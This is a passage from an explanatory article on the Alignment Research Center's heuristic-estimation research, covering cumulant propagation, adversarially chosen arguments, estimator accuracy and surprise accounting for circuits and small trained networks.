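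A circuit with m wires has about m² pairs of wires and m³ triples, so tracking all the cumulants quickly takes too much computation. In this system, an argument limits the work by listing the groups of wires whose cumulants the program should track. The program combines several arguments by merging their lists. For cumulants of many wires, tracking only the listed groups can reduce the computation from exponential to polynomial in the size of the circuit. Christiano and colleagues found that tracking higher cumulants kept improving the estimates in practice, but they did not publish those experiments. ARC later applied the same idea to neural networks.

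### When an estimated probability is negative

Cumulant propagation has all the properties in the table except respect for proofs, because treating untracked cumulants as zero can contradict the cumulants that the program tracks.

Suppose three bits, X, Y and Z, are each equal to 1 half the time. Y agrees with X on 95% of inputs and with Z on 95% of inputs. An argument tells the program to track the covariance of X and Y and of Y and Z, but not of X and Z. How often does Y differ from both X and Z?

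Call the answer p. Y differs from X for 5% of inputs and from Z for 5%. X and Z differ from each other exactly when Y differs from one of them but not both, which happens for 5% + 5% − 2p of inputs. But the program treats the covariance of X and Z as zero, which implies that they differ for 50% of inputs. Solving 50% = 10% − 2p gives p = −20%, an impossible probability. The paper gives a version with ordinary numbers. If X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has covariance 0.9 with both X and Z, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2, although a square is never negative.

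The simplest repair is to replace any negative probability with zero, but this discards the information that went into the estimate and breaks linearity. In the example, Y differs from X on 5% of inputs. This is the sum of the estimates for inputs where Y differs from both X and Z (−20%) and inputs where Y differs from X alone (25%). If we change −20% to 0%, the sum becomes 25%.

A better repair is to fill in the missing covariance by treating the two disagreements as independent, so that Y differs from both X and Z for 5% × 5% = 0.25% of inputs. This assumption matches a general method called *maximum entropy*, which selects the most random distribution that fits the known facts. The method works well for missing covariances but takes somewhat more computation.

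For higher cumulants, maximum entropy can fail. For example, a variable might have mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of zero. If the program treats the sixth cumulant as zero, it estimates that the average of (100X − X³)² is thousands below zero, which is impossible for a square. No maximum entropy distribution exists in this case, because for any distribution that fits these facts there is a more random one, and the sixth cumulants of these distributions grow without limit. In other cases a maximum entropy distribution exists, but Christiano and colleagues did not know how to approximate its estimate in a reasonable time.

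### How this differs from earlier ideas

Terence Tao described the presumption of independence in a 2012 blog post, calling it the "basic heuristic". When there is an obvious correlation but no others are suspected, his advanced rule is to account for its cause and then treat the events as independent, for example by considering x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 separately. The 2022 paper keeps these rules, and its aim is to state them precisely enough for a program to apply, so that nobody has to judge whether a correlation is obvious.

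The mathematician Harald Cramér came closer to a formal method in 1936. His model replaces the primes with a random set that includes each whole number x with probability 1/ln x. If a statement is very likely to be true of the random set, it is probably true of the primes. But the model only applies to primes, and mathematicians have to judge which questions it suits. It also needs corrections, as the first estimate for twin primes did. Allowing any proven fact about the primes as a correction could lead to any conclusion.

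*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns a probability to every logical statement and revises these probabilities as new proofs arrive. It compares many prediction methods and gives more weight to those that have done well so far. A logical inductor would eventually rely on heuristic arguments if they kept making good predictions. But it weights arguments by their track record rather than their content, so giving it the heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture would not immediately change the probability it assigns to the conjecture.

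In an *interactive proof*, a prover with far more computing power than the verifier convinces it of a claim by answering its questions. The verifier can be nearly certain of the claim even if no short proof exists. However, for some claims the prover must do an exponential amount of work. Christiano and colleagues describe a heuristic estimator as an interactive proof system with very weak guarantees, and they hope it can work with provers of realistic power.

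### Has anyone found such an estimator?

Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes an efficient algorithm for Boolean circuits that has two of the six properties, linearity and respect for proofs. It reads a set of proofs, each of which establishes an inequality about how often certain circuits output 1. It then adds facts that must hold for related circuits. For example, a circuit's probability of outputting 1 is the average of its probabilities with the first input fixed at 0 and at 1. The algorithm then finds numbers that satisfy all of these conditions and uses them to calculate its estimate.

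This can give reasonable answers. One of Neyman's examples is a formula made up of k conditions, each involving three of the n input bits. A condition fails for only one of the eight settings of its three bits, so a natural first estimate is that the formula is true for a fraction (7/8)ᵏ of inputs. Neyman then corrects this estimate for each input bit, depending on which values the conditions require of that bit. With the right proofs, the algorithm arrives at the same corrected estimate.

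But many sets of numbers usually satisfy the conditions, and the algorithm uses whichever it finds first. Neyman considered using the centre of the set of solutions instead. If nothing is known about three circuits, this gives each a probability of 1/2. Now suppose someone adds a fourth circuit, which outputs 1 exactly when the other three all do, and supplies the inequalities that always hold between such circuits. These additions give no new information about the original three circuits, but their estimates rise to 14/25, or 56%. Irrelevant arguments can therefore change the revised method's estimates.

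Neyman also proved that, unless P = PP, no efficient estimator can have linearity and respect for proofs and also always estimate a probability between 0 and 1 for every circuit. If P = PP, an efficient program could determine, among other things, whether any given circuit outputs 1 for more than half of its inputs. Computer scientists generally believe that no efficient program can do this.

Neyman's theorem doesn't rule out an estimator with all six properties, because respect for proofs is a weaker requirement than always staying between 0 and 1. Respect for proofs constrains an estimate only once someone gives the estimator a proof about that quantity. An estimator could still return −20% for a circuit's probability, as long as the estimate rose to at least zero once the estimator had the short proof that this probability can't be negative.

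Nobody appears to have found an estimator with all six properties. In October 2024, Christiano and colleagues still described finding a reasonable estimator as an important and difficult open problem. They concluded that linearity and respect for proofs are too weak to identify a good estimator, and that none of the additional properties they had tried was adequate. Two of the original six properties are informal and would have to be made precise before anyone could prove that an estimator has all six.

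The goal of matching sampling, which the Alignment Research Center adopted in 2025, is narrower because it allows a different estimator for each type of network. Mean, covariance and cumulant propagation are all legitimate methods for this goal, even though cumulant propagation does not satisfy the 2022 list. By this standard, an estimated probability of −20% is judged by the size of its error, like any other estimate.

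## Can such a program be misled by valid arguments?

A valid argument can move even a good estimator away from the truth. In the simplest example from the 2022 paper, A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and we want to estimate A + B + C. If we know nothing about them, the estimate is 0. If someone then proves that A is 1, the estimate should rise to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

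If B and C are as unpredictable as coin flips, this happens one time in four. In the other three cases the proof brings the estimate closer to the truth, and the average squared error across all four cases falls from 3 to 2. The proof helps on average but can make a particular estimate worse. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues left *monotonic improvement* off their list of desirable properties. An estimator with this property would never get further from the truth when given a new argument, and they don't expect even an ideal estimator to have it.

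### Choosing arguments to mislead

An adversary can mislead an estimator far more than chance does. Suppose a sum has 1,000 terms, each +1 or −1, and 510 of them are +1. The sum is 20 and the default estimate is 0. An adversary could correctly prove the values of the 490 negative terms, leave out the rest, and bring the estimate down to −490.

Proofs of the other 510 terms would correct the estimate. But an appendix to the 2022 paper gives examples where an estimator may never settle on the right answer, however many arguments it sees. One is the infinite sum f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …, where s is between 1/2 and 1. Each f(x) is +1 or −1 without any pattern, so the only way to learn a value is to compute it. With s = 2/3, the first four terms have sizes 1, 0.63, 0.48 and 0.40. The whole sum is almost certainly finite, with a typical size of about 1.9, because the positive and negative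 terms largely cancel. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. So however many terms the estimator has seen, an adversary can push its estimate as high or as low as they like by proving more terms of one sign.

Having two opponents take turns, one trying to raise the estimate and the other trying to lower it, doesn't work either. Suppose each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, which averages 0. The first opponent proves terms worth 2 and the second proves terms worth −1. The −1s are twice as common, so the second opponent finds them earlier in the sum, where terms count for more, but this doesn't make up for their smaller size. With s = 2/3, the estimate rises without limit and reaches about 59 after a million rounds, although the true sum has a typical size of about 2.7.

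A proven bound on the answer doesn't help either. Suppose any total of the first sum above 1 counts as 1 and any total below −1 counts as −1, so the answer provably lies between −1 and 1. An adversary can bring the estimate close to −1 by proving roughly 150,000 negative terms that add up to −100, because the remaining terms almost certainly can't make up the difference. Someone else can then prove enough positive terms to take the proven total above 100, which moves the estimate to nearly 1. The two can continue like this forever.

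Christiano and colleagues conclude that an estimate based on untrusted arguments is robust only if it accounts for how the arguments were selected. For example, if we know that an adversary searched for the argument that would raise the estimate most, their failure to find a stronger one is informative. An estimator that is given only the arguments can't use this information.

Suppose an argument computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. The 2024 paper says we could either require the estimator to detect this selection, or let it add up the terms it receives and find a separate way to recognise that the argument is poor. Christiano and colleagues suggest surprise accounting for the second option, because it penalises an argument for every computation it contains. They acknowledge that an adversary could still mislead the estimator, but the penalty would help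 people who are honestly looking for good arguments, by favouring short explanations over long lists of computed terms.

### A test that allows for adversaries

These counterexamples are sums without any pattern, in which large positive and negative parts nearly cancel. Christiano and colleagues think cherry-picking may prevent convergence only for such badly behaved quantities, and the test they propose for an estimator depends on this. If an informal argument that experts find convincing gives the estimate μ for a quantity X, some formal version π of it must satisfy

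Ẽ(X, π, Π) ≈ μ for every collection of arguments Π.

An adversary may choose Π, so π has to be good enough that the estimate stays close to its original value whatever Π contains. How close depends on the problem. For the probability that SHA-256 outputs all zeros, arguments that shift the estimate by about 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but one that shifted it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major advance in codebreaking.

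An estimator might pass the test for a quantity like the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, which is estimated at about 5 × 10⁷². An adversary can list twin primes, and each pair raises the estimate by almost 1, but a list of a billion billion pairs would make no noticeable difference. Shifting the estimate by 1% would take an argument that covers an enormous number of pairs at once, and nobody knows of one. Christiano and colleagues write that if a subtler kind of cherry-picking affected ordinary quantities too, the test would be impossible to pass and the whole project would be in question.

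### Revising an estimate for Fermat's equation

Estimates can also get worse when everyone argues in good faith. Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in the 1990s, so we can compare heuristic estimates with the truth. The 2022 paper makes such estimates with a standard argument that goes back to Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam.

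For n = 4, let a be the larger of a and b. Then a⁴ + b⁴ is between a⁴ and 2a⁴. That range contains a⁴ whole numbers, of which a have the form a⁴ + b⁴ (one for each b from 1 to a) and about 0.19a are fourth powers. If we treat the two properties as independent, the chance that some number has both is about 0.19/a². When a is less than 6, the range contains no fourth powers. When a = 6, it contains one, which gives a chance of 1/216, or 0.5%. Combining the chances for all values of a gives 2.8%. Further considerations change this estimate as follows.

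| Consideration added | Estimated chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| Dividing out a common factor gives a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

The first revision is a direct check. The only fourth power between 6⁴ = 1,296 and twice that is 7⁴ = 2,401, and their difference, 1,105, is not a fourth power. The second uses the fact that if a and b share a factor, dividing it out gives a smaller solution. If there is no smaller solution, we only need to consider values of b that share no factor with a, about 61% of them on average.

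The third revision raises the estimate by 18%, because numbers that cluster in the same part of the range are more likely to coincide. The fourth compares remainders after division by 5. A match is slightly less likely than in the earlier estimate if a is not a multiple of 5, and four times as likely if it is. On balance, the estimate rises by a third.

There are in fact no solutions, so the first two considerations improved the estimate and the last two made it worse, although all four are valid. Other divisors lead to similar adjustments in both directions. Checking more cases improves the estimate much more, because large solutions are so unlikely that a modest number of checks raises the estimated chance that there is no solution to 99.99%.

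For n = 3 the same argument fails. The expected number of solutions grows without limit, so the estimated probability of a solution is 1. But it grows so slowly that we should expect only about three solutions with numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Common factors don't explain this, since accounting for them only reduces the expected number to 61% of its earlier value.

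The explanation begins with an identity. If a³ + b³ = c³, then x³ + y³ = z³ for

x = a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹

y = −a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹

z = 3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶)

Each solution therefore generates much larger ones, so solutions of different sizes are not independent. More careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0. Mathematicians found this centuries before they could prove Fermat's last theorem for every exponent.

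Before anyone knew the identity, the estimate of 1 could have looked like a good example for the test, and an estimator that kept it would have been wrong. The test is only as reliable as the experts' judgement that no important structure is missing. Christiano and colleagues consider the case of n = 3 unusual. They point to a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, which Euler conjectured in 1769 had no solutions. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, spaced very far apart. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

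### When two good arguments combine badly

The example of network routes from the 2022 paper shows how merging two good arguments can go wrong. Each route is a *Hamiltonian cycle*, a round trip that visits every point once along one-way links. Its weight is the product of its links' weights, and the task is to estimate the total weight of all the cycles.

The crudest estimate multiplies the number of round trips by the average link weight raised to the power of the number of points. Someone might point out that every round trip leaves each point exactly once, which suggests replacing the power with the product of the average weights of the links out of each point. Someone else might point out that every trip also enters each point exactly once, which suggests using the average weights of the links into each point.

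The two estimates can have opposite signs. Suppose there are three points, and the links have weights 3 (from 1 to 2), −2 (from 1 to 3), 2 (from 2 to 1), −1 (from 2 to 3), 1 (from 3 to 1) and 1 (from 3 to 2). The estimate from outgoing links is 0.5 and the estimate from incoming links is −9. The two possible round trips have weights −3 and −4, so the true total is −7.

If all the weights are positive, Christiano and colleagues merge the estimates by treating the two corrections as unrelated and applying both, as in the example of the three people and three jobs. This can go wrong, for example when the link from 1 to 2 has weight 100 and the other five links have weight 1. The two round trips then have weights 100 and 1, so the total is 101. The average link weight is 17.5, which gives a crude estimate of 2 × 17.5³, or about 10,719. The estimates from outgoing links and from incoming links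 are both 2 × 50.5 × 1 × 1 = 101, which is exactly right. Each correction divides the crude estimate by about 106, so applying both gives 0.95.

Both arguments correct the same mistake. The crude estimate in effect picks three links at random and allows the heavy link to appear two or three times, which never happens in a round trip. If we require from the start that the three links be different, their average product is 50.5 and the crude estimate becomes 101. The two arguments then have nothing left to correct, so the merged estimate is also 101. For larger networks, Christiano and colleagues use a further presumption of independence to estimate how often a link repeats. They believe that whenever an estimate fails like this, someone has overlooked a heuristic argument. They found it here, but an estimator would need a general merging rule that doesn't depend on someone diagnosing each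 failure.

### Errors that an estimator can't predict

The 2024 paper explores the *principle of unpredictable errors* as a possible source of such a rule. The principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. It comes from the theory of rational belief, which holds that a person who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise their estimate should raise it today.

The simplest formal version is *iterated estimation*. If Π′ is part of a larger collection of arguments Π, then

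Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′).

The inner expression is the estimate the program would return if it had all the arguments. The outer estimator has only some of them, and its estimate of the inner expression should equal its current estimate of Y. In the example of the square roots of 101 to 120, the estimate for the sum of the twenty digits is 90.5 after the proof about √101. Suppose we ask the program to estimate what it would return if it also had the proof about √102. That proof would lower the estimate to 90, but the program hasn't processed it yet, so it should return 90.5. If it returned 91, it would be predicting that its current estimate was too low.

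A second property, *error orthogonality*, requires that the error in one estimate can't be predicted from another estimate either. In symbols,

Ẽ((Y − Ẽ(Y, Π)) · Ẽ(X, Π₁), Π₂) = 0,

where Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π. If this failed, we could improve the estimate of Y by adding some multiple of the estimate of X. The condition that Π₂ is part of Π matters. If Π and Π₁ are empty and Π₂ contains the proof about √101, the program can see that the earlier estimate of 90 was half a point too low. With X as the sixth digit of √101, which had an estimate of 4.5 before the proof, the expression equals 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25.

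Christiano and colleagues find both properties compelling but see two problems with them. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about its own output and returning its current estimate, which would make it no better at anything else. The properties also put few constraints on the program's behaviour on simple inputs, because even the simplest case involves a quantity defined by the program's own code.

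### Measuring errors over many problems

To avoid this self-reference, the paper also tries replacing the estimator's own estimate of its errors with an average over similar problems. We choose a probability distribution over these problems and a quantity X that is easy to compute for each one. An estimate of Y is *accurate* with respect to X if its error is uncorrelated with X, meaning that the average of (Y − estimate) × X is zero. Adding a multiple of X to the estimate then can't reduce the average squared error.

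For example, suppose each problem is to find 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average. It is also *self-accurate*, because its error, 2c₁, is uncorrelated with the estimate. But it is not accurate with respect to c₁, because adding 2c₁ makes it exact.

This gives a precise standard for merging. The merged estimate should be self-accurate and accurate with respect to every estimate that went into it. Linear regression, the usual statistical method for finding the best weighted sum of several predictors, always meets this standard. The question is whether a program can calculate the weights efficiently.

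The first case study is the average product of n correlated normal variables with mean 0. This equals a sum over all ways of pairing the variables, where each pairing contributes the product of the covariances of its pairs. There are three ways to pair four variables but about 655 million ways to pair twenty. An argument can quickly add up a structured part of this sum, such as all the pairings that only match variables within the same group of four.

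Suppose two arguments each cover N pairings and share k of them. Regression gives each result a weight of N/(N + k), so we add the results if the arguments share no pairings and count the result only once if they share all of them. To merge the arguments this way, we need to know k. Christiano and colleagues proved that finding the overlap exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle, which computer scientists believe no efficient program can do. They also conjecture that no efficient method can merge such arguments accurately, even one that doesn't find the exact overlap.

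Approximate merging picks pairings at random from one argument and checks how many belong to the other. But the method can take exponentially long when the arguments overlap almost completely. Christiano and colleagues believe a different form of regression would avoid this, but would probably not preserve self-accuracy.

The second case study is the *permanent* of a table of numbers. If the table shows who can do which job, the permanent is the number of ways to give each person a different job they can do. The paper compares estimates of the permanent based on the row totals, the column totals and the overall total. The table below shows which properties each estimate has. For every estimate except the last, the results are based on average performance on tables of independent normal numbers.

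| Estimate | Right on average | Self-accurate | Never negative if no entry is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row totals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Column totals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overall total | Only if the number of rows is odd | Not for more than two rows | Yes |
| All three, merged by regression | Yes | Yes | No |
| Row estimate × column estimate ÷ overall estimate | No | No | Yes |

The last row is the method that gave exactly 1 for Anna, Ben and Carla. It is not defined for every table of normal numbers, and Christiano and colleagues know of no natural distribution over which it is accurate. Regression has the accuracy properties but gives about 1.8 for the same three people. If one person could do one job and nobody could do anything else, it would estimate a negative number of assignments. Its weights suit tables of random positive and negative numbers, and a different distribution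 would give different weights. Christiano and colleagues consider this arbitrary choice of distribution perhaps the approach's greatest weakness, because they want an estimate that depends only on the arguments.

They rejected accuracy as a substitute for the original principle, but still think it plausible that some further property, together with linearity and respect for proofs, would single out reasonable estimators. Neyman had considered another candidate in his thesis, which lets an estimator treat its own earlier estimates as known numbers, but that also requires the estimator to reason about its own output.

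### Work since 2024

When ARC released the paper, it said that most of the work dated from 2023 and that it had since turned to *activation modelling*. This means learning a description of the statistical properties of a network's internal values that can be used to answer questions about the network. ARC regards this as a different perspective on the same problem. It has also reported fairly general estimation methods that are competitive with sampling on problems that can be expressed as the average of a random product, as the first case study can.

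The 2026 account of the Alignment Research Center's plans proposes to collect arguments by monitoring a network's training, detecting structure as it appears and turning it into advice for an estimator. The advice would then come from a known process instead of an unknown and possibly hostile source. This fits the 2022 paper's conclusion that a robust estimate has to account for how the arguments were selected. The process could still miss some kinds of structure more often than others.

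## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

A program that searches a network for structure needs a way to tell which of two explanations is better. Gross and colleagues judged their proofs by length and by the tightness of the guarantee. But they counted length in arithmetic operations and the guarantee in percentage points, so the two can't be added into a single score. Surprise accounting, from Hilton's 2024 post for the Alignment Research Center, measures both sides in bits:

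total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the facts that must be true of the circuit or network for the explanation to describe it. A fact that had a 50% chance of being true adds 1 bit. A fact that follows from something already established adds nothing. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we know the explanation. The first part corresponds to the length of a proof and the second to the looseness of its bound. An explanation is better when the sum of the two is lower.

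### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's example is a Boolean circuit of AND and OR gates with eight inputs. The circuit has two halves that read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. In each half, four gates take two inputs each, two more gates combine the results, and one more combines those. Any wire into a gate may pass through a NOT gate, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

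Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits. A brute-force proof would check the same number of cases.

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three of the four possible pairs of inputs. This adds 1 bit to the total surprise, because the gate could equally have been AND. Each TRUE output then has log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise instead of 1, so the total falls from 256 bits to 1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107.25 bits. The explanation removes more than half of the surprise, but it is not a proof, because it would lead us to expect about 64 FALSE outputs.

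The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every wire into a gate in one half has a counterpart in the other half, and there are 15 pairs, including the two wires into the final gate. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In the later layers, either both wires have one or neither does. Describing this pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation. Because of the pattern, corresponding wires tend to disagree, which makes it less likely that both halves are FALSE at once.

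Hilton gives the size of this effect but not the calculation. We count TRUE as +1 and FALSE as −1, and measure the correlation of two wires by the average of their product. This is 1 if they always agree and −1 if they always disagree, so the correlation starts at −1 in the first layer. For two corresponding gates, one in each half, we suppose that matching inputs have correlation −c. The two inputs to any one gate come from separate parts of the circuit, so they are independent. Since we haven't noticed any pattern in the AND and OR gates yet, we treat each gate's type as a coin flip, and each wire is then TRUE half the time on average.

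With inputs a and b, an AND gate outputs (a + b + ab − 1)/2 and an OR gate outputs (a + b − ab + 1)/2. Multiplying these expressions and averaging gives the following results.

| Gate in one half | Gate in the other half | Average product of their outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | (1 − c)²/4 |
| OR | OR | (1 − c)²/4 |
| AND | OR | −(1 + c)²/4 |
| OR | AND | −(1 + c)²/4 |

The four combinations are equally likely, so the average is [(1 − c)² − (1 + c)²]/8 = −c/2. Each layer of gates halves the correlation. Putting NOT gates on both wires or neither leaves the product unchanged, so the correlation goes from −1 to −1/2, −1/4 and finally −1/8 at the last gate. Two wires that are each TRUE half the time and have a correlation of −1/8 are both FALSE with probability (1 − 1/8)/4 = 7/32, so the final OR gate outputs TRUE with probability 25/32, or 0.78125. The total is 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125)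 ≈ 107.17 bits, which is hardly better than before.

The improvement comes from the last pattern, in which every AND gate in one half of the circuit is matched by an OR gate in the other, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. A statement or its negation is always true, so the output is no longer surprising. The pattern itself adds 7 bits to the total, one for each pair of gates.

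| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, with the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, with the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The best explanation here amounts to a proof, but that won't always be true. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, Hilton would not expect to find a better explanation than treating its output as random.

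### When to stop looking for a better explanation

Hilton suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of *optimisation* that produced the behaviour. Optimisation can also be measured in bits, since picking the best of 2ᵏ random candidates amounts to k bits. Hilton built the circuit by choosing one half at random, copying and negating it, and joining the two halves with an OR gate. Compared with choosing every gate at random, this settles 23 yes-or-no choices, the same number the explanation relies on. He argues that if the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

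He allowed that his construction might be redundant in some way, and it is. A circuit can output TRUE every time without its halves being exact opposites. For example, "x₁ or x₂" and "(not x₁) or (not x₂)" are both TRUE when x₁ and x₂ differ, but they are never both FALSE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. For each pair of corresponding gates, only one of the four combinations of AND and OR spoils the result, and the NOT gates further along determine which one. The explanation therefore only has to state that none of the seven pairs is the bad combination. Each of these facts had a 3/4 chance of being true and adds 0.415 bits of surprise instead of 1, which lowers the total from 23 bits to 16 + 7 × 0.415 ≈ 18.9.

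Hilton's construction thus involved more optimisation than the behaviour required. A match between the two numbers is good evidence that an explanation is nearly complete, but it doesn't prove that no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

Surprise accounting also provides a way to decide whether a lookup table, which lists the output for every input, counts as an explanation. For the circuit, a table would replace 0 + 256 bits with 256 + 0, which is no improvement. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, there may be no explanation with a lower total, and then Hilton considers the table good enough. If the network has learned a rule, an explanation that uses the rule should have a lower total. For example, a table of which of 1,000 numbers are even takes 1,000 bits, while showing that a network uses only the last digit should take far fewer.

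### Counting bits in a trained network

ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the optimisation used to select the network. Nobody knows exactly how much optimisation went into a trained network, but it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. ARC has done this accounting for a ten-weight network in its AlgZoo collection. The network reads two numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller one. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs.

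The network's answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are always positive, but their values depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four of the regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. The other two regions contain the inputs where x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal, and the coefficients there must be almost the same. ARC counted the surprise as follows.

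| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to about one part in 2¹¹ in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC also rescaled the network into an equivalent standard form. This added no surprise, because the rescaling works for any weights and so doesn't depend on luck. The explanation predicts the error rate almost exactly, so hardly any surprise remains. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal in the last two regions.

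This method checks the regions one at a time, and their number grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise of the explanation would soon far exceed the number of bits in the weights. For a network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and it is less certain that it fully understood the network. ARC now puts more emphasis on comparing an estimate's error with the computation it takes, partly because that is easier to work with.

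For large networks, Hilton wants a program to do the search. It would start with a generic explanation that has adjustable parameters, like the choice between "same" and "different" for each pair of NOT gates in the circuit. For a network, these could be the parameters of an activation model. The program would then adjust them to minimise the total surprise, using *gradient descent*, the method of repeated small improvements that also trains networks. Hilton expects this has to happen while the network is being trained. Otherwise the explanation might not account for how training shaped the network, including any *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour planted to appear only on certain inputs.

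### What the circuit could have been

The bit counts in these examples depend on a *reference class*, meaning the circuits we might have been looking at and how likely each one was. When a reader asked why the final OR gate adds only 1 bit, Hilton replied that this follows from the somewhat arbitrary choice to consider only AND and OR gates, with the two equally likely. If each gate could have been any of four types, the OR gate would add 2 bits, and so would the right match for each of the seven gates in the other half. The total for the same explanation would then be 31 bits instead of 23.

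Hilton called this arbitrariness an obstacle to formalising surprise accounting and said that a paper in preparation would not resolve it. ARC wants to allow explanations that use other reference classes, or combine several. It might even allow subjective ones that don't correspond to any precise set of probabilities. Hilton acknowledged that much of the accounting therefore remains ambiguous or informal. Christiano and colleagues had the same difficulty choosing a distribution when they measured an estimator's errors over many problems.

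The choice of default estimate matters even more than the choice of gate types. The figure of 256 bits for no explanation treats the circuit's outputs on different inputs as 256 independent coin flips, but the outputs are related because they all come from the same circuit. We can calculate how often a random circuit of this shape outputs TRUE for every input.

Let p be the probability that two corresponding wires are never both FALSE. In the first layer p is 1/2, the chance that exactly one of the two wires has a NOT gate. If two corresponding gates are both OR gates, their outputs are never both FALSE if at least one of their two pairs of inputs has this property, which has probability 2p − p². If one is AND and the other OR, both pairs must have it, which has probability p². If both are AND gates, some input makes both outputs FALSE. The average over the four combinations is (2p + p²)/4,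 and by symmetry, randomly placed NOT gates don't change it. Applying this rule three times, starting from 1/2, gives 0.313, 0.181 and 0.098. The final gate is OR half the time, so about 4.9% of these circuits always output TRUE.

Seen this way, the behaviour carries only about 4.3 bits of surprise, so giving no explanation scores better than Hilton's 23 bits. The same would happen in any example if the default estimate were a perfectly calculated probability. The total would then be the surprise of the explanation and the behaviour both being true, which can't be less than the surprise of the behaviour alone. An explanation can lower the total only if the default estimate misses connections that the explanation supplies. Surprise accounting therefore needs a fixed rule for what the estimator assumes before it receives any explanation. Finding that rule is the same unsolved problem as finding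 a good heuristic estimator.

It is also unclear what should count toward an argument's surprise. Suppose an argument has a program track the covariance between two wires in a circuit with 1,000 wires. Specifying one of the 499,500 pairs takes about 19 bits. If both wires are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9, taking the covariance into account changes the predicted distribution by only about 1.2 bits per input. One could also count the computation involved, but in the ten-weight network ARC counted no bits for steps that work for any weights.

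### How it differs from description length

Total surprise resembles the *minimum description length* principle, a method for choosing between statistical models of a dataset. In its basic form, the principle selects the hypothesis that minimizes the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data when encoded using that hypothesis. Hilton's post compares total surprise to the *Bayesian information criterion*, which is similar. Expressed in bits, this criterion adds ½ log₂ n for each adjustable parameter, where n is the number of data points, to the surprise of the data under the best-fitting model.

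For example, suppose a coin lands heads 640 times in 1,024 flips. If we assume the coin is fair, the flips carry 1,024 bits. If we instead fit the probability of heads, which gives 62.5%, the flips carry about 977 bits and the parameter adds 5 more. The total is 982 bits, so the biased coin is the better explanation by this criterion.

Hilton says that surprise accounting and minimum description length share a basic idea but apply it to different problems. If we treat the circuit's 256 inputs and their outputs as a dataset, minimum description length would select a much simpler circuit that always outputs TRUE. This simpler circuit describes the data perfectly but doesn't explain why the given circuit behaves as it does. A heuristic explanation has to account for the given circuit, however complicated it is.

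Statisticians also had trouble deciding how to measure the length of an explanation. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, there is a principled way to encode data given a hypothesis, but no clear guidelines for encoding the hypotheses themselves. This is the counterpart of the reference-class problem. The solution was to drop the separate code for the hypothesis, which the mathematics turned out not to require. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) explains how a single code can encode the data directly, with a length that generally can't be split into a part for the hypothesis and a part for the data.

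ARC can't easily adopt this solution. A statistician who only wants to compare classes of models doesn't need a separate description of the best hypothesis, but ARC wants to give the explanation to a program that will use it to answer further questions. The explanation therefore has to be written out separately, and its complexity has to be counted.

### Rare events

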